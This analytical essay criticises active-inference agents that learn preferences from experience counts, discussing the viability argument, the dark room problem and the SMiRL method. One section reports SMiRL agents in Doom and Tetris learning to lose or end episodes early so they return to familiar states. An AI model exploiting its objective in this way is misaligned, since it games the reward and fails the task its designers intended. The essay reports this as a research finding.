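A robot that learns its preferences by counting how often it experiences each outcome can come to prefer a familiar wall to its own charger. This is odd, because the method's defenders appeal to survival. In their frozen-lake paper, Sajid and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to achieve any outcome it keeps experiencing, and that achievable outcomes keep it viable, meaning able to carry on in its environment. They conclude that an agent stays viable by preferring what it has often experienced.

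### The argument from survival

The argument works best for an animal that could have died. Suppose that half of all dens are safe and the rest carry a 1% risk of death each night. Fewer than one animal in a hundred would survive 500 nights in a dangerous den. If an animal has slept in the same den for 500 nights, the probability that the den is safe is therefore 0.993. The animal is right to prefer the den it knows, even if it doesn't know what makes a den dangerous.

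*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) starts from the more general idea that anything that lasts has an attracting set, a limited range of states that it keeps returning to. An organism whose temperature drifted without limit would soon die. An organism that is still alive must have stayed in states it could survive, so its record of those states is a rough guide to which states it can live in.

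Because the aim is to persist, Sajid and colleagues count any lasting, consistent behaviour as success, even in an agent that seeks out holes.

### When failure doesn't remove the agent

On the frozen lake, survival is not evidence that what the agent often experienced was good for it, because an agent that falls into the hole is back on the starting square in the next episode with its counts intact. Similarly, if an animal were certain to survive 500 nights in either kind of den, its survival would leave the probability of a safe den at 0.5. The high counts for the hole and the grey wall therefore show only that the agent spent a long time there.

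Defining success as consistency doesn't help. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives under the sofa every morning and spins its wheels until the battery is flat behaves consistently, so this definition would count it as successful unless its behaviour changed.

In the paper on Pepper, Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that learned preferences and habits may conflict with objective goals, and they mention kleptomania, a compulsion to steal. They don't simulate it, but a counting agent would treat theft much as it treats the hole. Each theft would make theft more familiar and so more preferred. The agent would count arrests too, so if it was arrested often enough, it would come to prefer being arrested. A person with kleptomania may badly want to stop, but a counting agent would have no reason to, because it judges outcomes only by how often it has experienced them.

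Even when failure is fatal, how often an agent experiences something is a poor measure of how much it needs it. Suppose someone spends eight hours a day asleep, 15 hours active and one hour eating. Counting hours gives a preference of 0.333 for sleeping, 0.625 for being active and 0.042 for eating, so the log preference for being active is 2.7 nats higher than for eating. An agent with these preferences that chose one hour at a time would never eat. Separate counts for each hour of the day could restore its usual mealtimes, but it would then eat at those times whether or not it was hungry. Counting also fails to reflect harm that arrives late. A person can smoke every day for 30 years, and record almost 11,000 days of smoking, before falling ill.

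Repeated experience also does not prove that the agent can achieve an outcome, since the outcome may just happen to it. A robot left outside through a wet month will come to prefer being wet, and will stay in the rain even if its owner later opens the shed.

### The dark room

Critics of active inference raised a related difficulty years earlier. If agents act to reduce surprise, they should find a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

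Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Sensations in a dark room hardly vary, so their entropy, H(S), is low, but the relevant quantity is H(S|m), the average surprise under the agent's model m. If the model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, every moment in the dark carries a surprise of 4.6 nats, and the agent will leave. Animals that evolved in caves stay in the dark because their model gives it a high probability.

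This answer depends on where the model's probabilities come from. Thornton points out that if they are only the frequencies of the data an agent has received, the agent should block out its senses or move into the nearest dark room. A counting agent gets its preferences from these frequencies. Suppose a robot has spent 1,000 steps in lit rooms and none in the dark. If its counts start at 1, it prefers light by 6.9 nats. If a power cut then keeps it in the dark for 2,000 steps, it prefers darkness by 0.7 nats and has no reason to leave when the lights come back on. With a fixed preference for light, it would still want to leave as much as it did at the start.

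According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the prior beliefs that make a dark room surprising can be innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, or learned from experience. Friston's answer holds for innate beliefs, but for learned ones it holds only until the agent has spent enough time in the room to stop finding it surprising.

Thornton makes the broader point that agents can all minimise surprise and still behave differently, depending on how they calculate probabilities. Thornton's example is four imaginary camera robots at a football match, which respond differently when a pink blob appears in view. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper image. Another treats blobs as normal and does nothing. A third, which treats plain areas of colour as improbable, wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises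 a pink elephant and flees. Clark replies that selection would narrow the range of possible measures of surprise, because robots with an unsuitable one would not survive to reproduce. But Pepper accumulated its preferences within a single lifetime, without any selection among them.

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone revived the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's main task is to reduce errors in its predictions. They argue that hunger doesn't answer the objection, because someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier. They accept that people would leave a dark room if they predicted that they don't linger in such places, but a theorist could explain any behaviour by adding a prediction like this one. Sun and Firestone compare this kind of explanation to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves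 because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as an explanation that would fit anything.

The charge is weaker against an artificial agent with a handwritten preference, because an engineer can read the distribution beforehand and work out what the agent should do. It is stronger against the viability argument. If whatever an agent keeps doing counts as both what it prefers and what keeps it viable, no lasting behaviour could show that the argument is wrong.

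Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that organisms make optimistic predictions and act to fulfil them. An animal in a famine still expects adequate blood sugar, so it keeps looking for food. Some of these bodily predictions are precise from birth. Others become precise through repetition or learning from parents and peers. A hunger striker can temporarily give a political commitment more weight than hunger. Van de Cruys and colleagues say the theory makes testable predictions once someone has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations "given their viability conditions".

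In this account, the initial expectations tie the agent's preferences to survival, and repetition only adds to them. If an agent learns its preferences by counting what it experiences, its preference for being well fed would weaken with every hungry day, and after a long enough famine it would prefer hunger.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that keep the body in perfect balance, and they doubt that anyone would stay. They also argue that an optimistic prediction is one that matches what a person wants, so appealing to optimistic predictions brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. An engineer can accept this, since a designer can supply desires, but it counts against the idea that an agent could do without them.

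In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) rely on curiosity instead. Reducing prediction error over the long term favours exploration, which leads the agent out of the room. Sun and Firestone object that people also replay songs they know by heart, which teaches them nothing. Curiosity also won't reliably move a counting agent that has already settled, since on the frozen lake it faded as the counts grew.

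### Belief and desire

An agent's preferences are meant to represent what it wants, but when it learns them by counting, they reflect what has happened. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single mental state can't be both a belief and a desire, because a belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied by changing the world. Someone who believes the fridge is full should drop the belief on finding it empty, but someone who wants it full should go shopping.

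Yon and colleagues are criticising theories in which one prediction both describes the world and drives action. To act on a false prediction, such as "I am holding the cup", the brain has to trust the prediction and discount the sensory evidence against it. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach for a cup and correct the movement if something disturbs it. They also mention addiction, in which people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

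Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, respond to the worry that active inference has no place for desires because its equations have no term called desire. They distinguish between formulations of the theory and argue that it is consistent with the everyday view that people act on beliefs, desires and intentions. The formulation that uses expected free energy separates predictions from preferences. Predictions, like beliefs, change with the evidence, while preferences, like desires, can stay the same when the preferred outcomes don't occur.

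Separating preferences from predictions solves a puzzle that Sun and Firestone raise about pessimistic predictions. People who expect to drink too much on a night out sometimes take less cash with them. If people acted to fulfil their predictions, these people would drink even more. Suppose someone gets drunk 80% of the time with plenty of cash and 20% of the time with little, and has a fixed preference that assigns a probability of 0.9 to staying sober. Taking plenty of cash has a risk of 1.36 nats and taking little has a risk of 0.04, so the person takes little.

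Suppose instead that the preference comes from counting past outcomes. If the person has always carried plenty of cash and got drunk on four nights out of five, the preference for getting drunk is 0.8. Taking plenty of cash then has a risk of zero, and taking little has a risk of 0.83, so the person takes plenty and gets drunk as usual. The agent still has two distributions, but its preference is a copy of what it predicts for its usual behaviour. Separating the two distributions therefore answers Yon and colleagues only if the preference has some other source.

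In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary. He defines desire as a chain of inferences from the agent's changing emotional state to the precision of its policies. Such an agent has a sense of whether things are going well or badly, which a table of counts doesn't provide.

### Surprise minimisation in a disruptive world

Seeking the familiar can nevertheless produce skilled behaviour. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already visited. After each step, the agent fits a probability density p to all the states it has seen in the current episode. Its reward for reaching the next state s is log p(s).

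SMiRL's preference is close to Pepper's preference for states with high counts, but SMiRL clears the record at the end of every episode. The agent keeps only its policy, a mapping from states to actions. The policy also takes the parameters of the density as an input, so the agent can learn that entering an unfamiliar state now may make later states more familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter, which is unfamiliar at first but then protects the robot from changing weather.

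One test of the method used a small version of Tetris, with a board four squares wide and ten high and pieces made of three squares. The density treats each square of the board separately. If a square has been full in 10% of the states so far, the agent scores −0.11 when it is empty and −2.30 when it is full. For a row of four such squares, the agent scores −0.42 when all are empty and −9.21 when all are full. New pieces keep arriving, so the agent can keep the board familiar only by completing rows, which removes them. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, as did an agent whose reward was a penalty for losing. Two agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles and got worse.

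In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoids learned to fall less often at the edge of a cliff, on a moving treadmill and on a pedestal where objects hit them.

Berseth and colleagues also measured how much disorder each environment creates by itself. They calculated the difference in entropy between the states a SMiRL agent visits and those a random agent visits, did the same for a novelty-seeking agent, and added the two differences. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 11.9 and novelty-seeking raised it by 1.5, for a total of −10.4. A negative total means that random behaviour already leads to about as much disorder as an agent can create, so an agent has to act to keep order. The two Doom scenarios scored −43.4 and −8.5. Among six Atari games, Assault scored −45.6 and Space Invaders −8.3, but River Raid scored 0.3, Gravitar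 4.3 and Berzerk 14.3. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games because these games create little disorder by themselves, so an agent can keep its surroundings familiar by doing very little.

TileWorld shows that change alone isn't enough. Its floor tiles kept changing but its walls did not, so Pepper could avoid the changes by facing a wall. An agent playing Tetris has no similar way to avoid the next piece.

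In two games, SMiRL agents learned to lose because losing was an easy way to return to familiar states. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible because the next one would begin in a familiar state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked their pieces into a single tower, which kept the board predictable until they lost. The researchers responded by clearing the board after a loss but continuing the episode with the same record of past states.

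SMiRL alone also didn't explore enough in a maze where enemies chased the agent and it could reach a safe room only through doors that moved from episode to episode. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later.

### What a designer has to build in

For the viability argument to hold, some outcomes must count as bad however often they occur. Animals have innate preferences that ensure this. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) bases its account of desire on "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. A robot would need fixed preferences, which Kim and colleagues reserve for whatever an agent must maintain to survive. Its designer has to know in advance what those preferences are, because the robot's own history won't reveal them until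 it is too late.

The agent also has to sense its needs. If it counts how often hunger and eating occur together, it can learn that it usually eats when hungry, but only if something has already made it eat. The simulated agent that searched for food and water on a grid avoided this problem because its designers gave it a formula for turning hunger into a preference for food.

Mortality could replace some of this knowledge, though it acts on populations rather than individuals. Suppose that 60 of 100 robots settle in front of a wall and run out of power, while the other 40 settle at their chargers. If the designer copies the survivors' preferences into the next 100 robots, they will all start out preferring the charger. If the next 100 start with equal counts instead, about 60 will again end up at the wall, because they inherit nothing from the survivors. In a simulation, the designer also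 decides what kills a robot, which is another way of specifying what is bad.

What surprises an agent also depends on which types of observation it receives, as Berseth and colleagues note, and they suggest that designers could use this to set tasks. Their humanoids sensed the rotation of their joints and the speed of their limbs, so an uncontrolled fall was surprising. A robot that sensed only the colour of the sky might not have detected a fall.

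An agent that meets all these conditions may still be of no use to anyone. A cleaning robot that never leaves its charger is viable, for example. To get useful work from a SMiRL agent, Berseth and colleagues could fill its record with states they had chosen before it began, so that it would seek those states as familiar ones. When they put a checkerboard pattern into the Tetris agent's record, it arranged its pieces to resemble one. Eight recordings of walking helped a humanoid learn to walk faster and with fewer falls.
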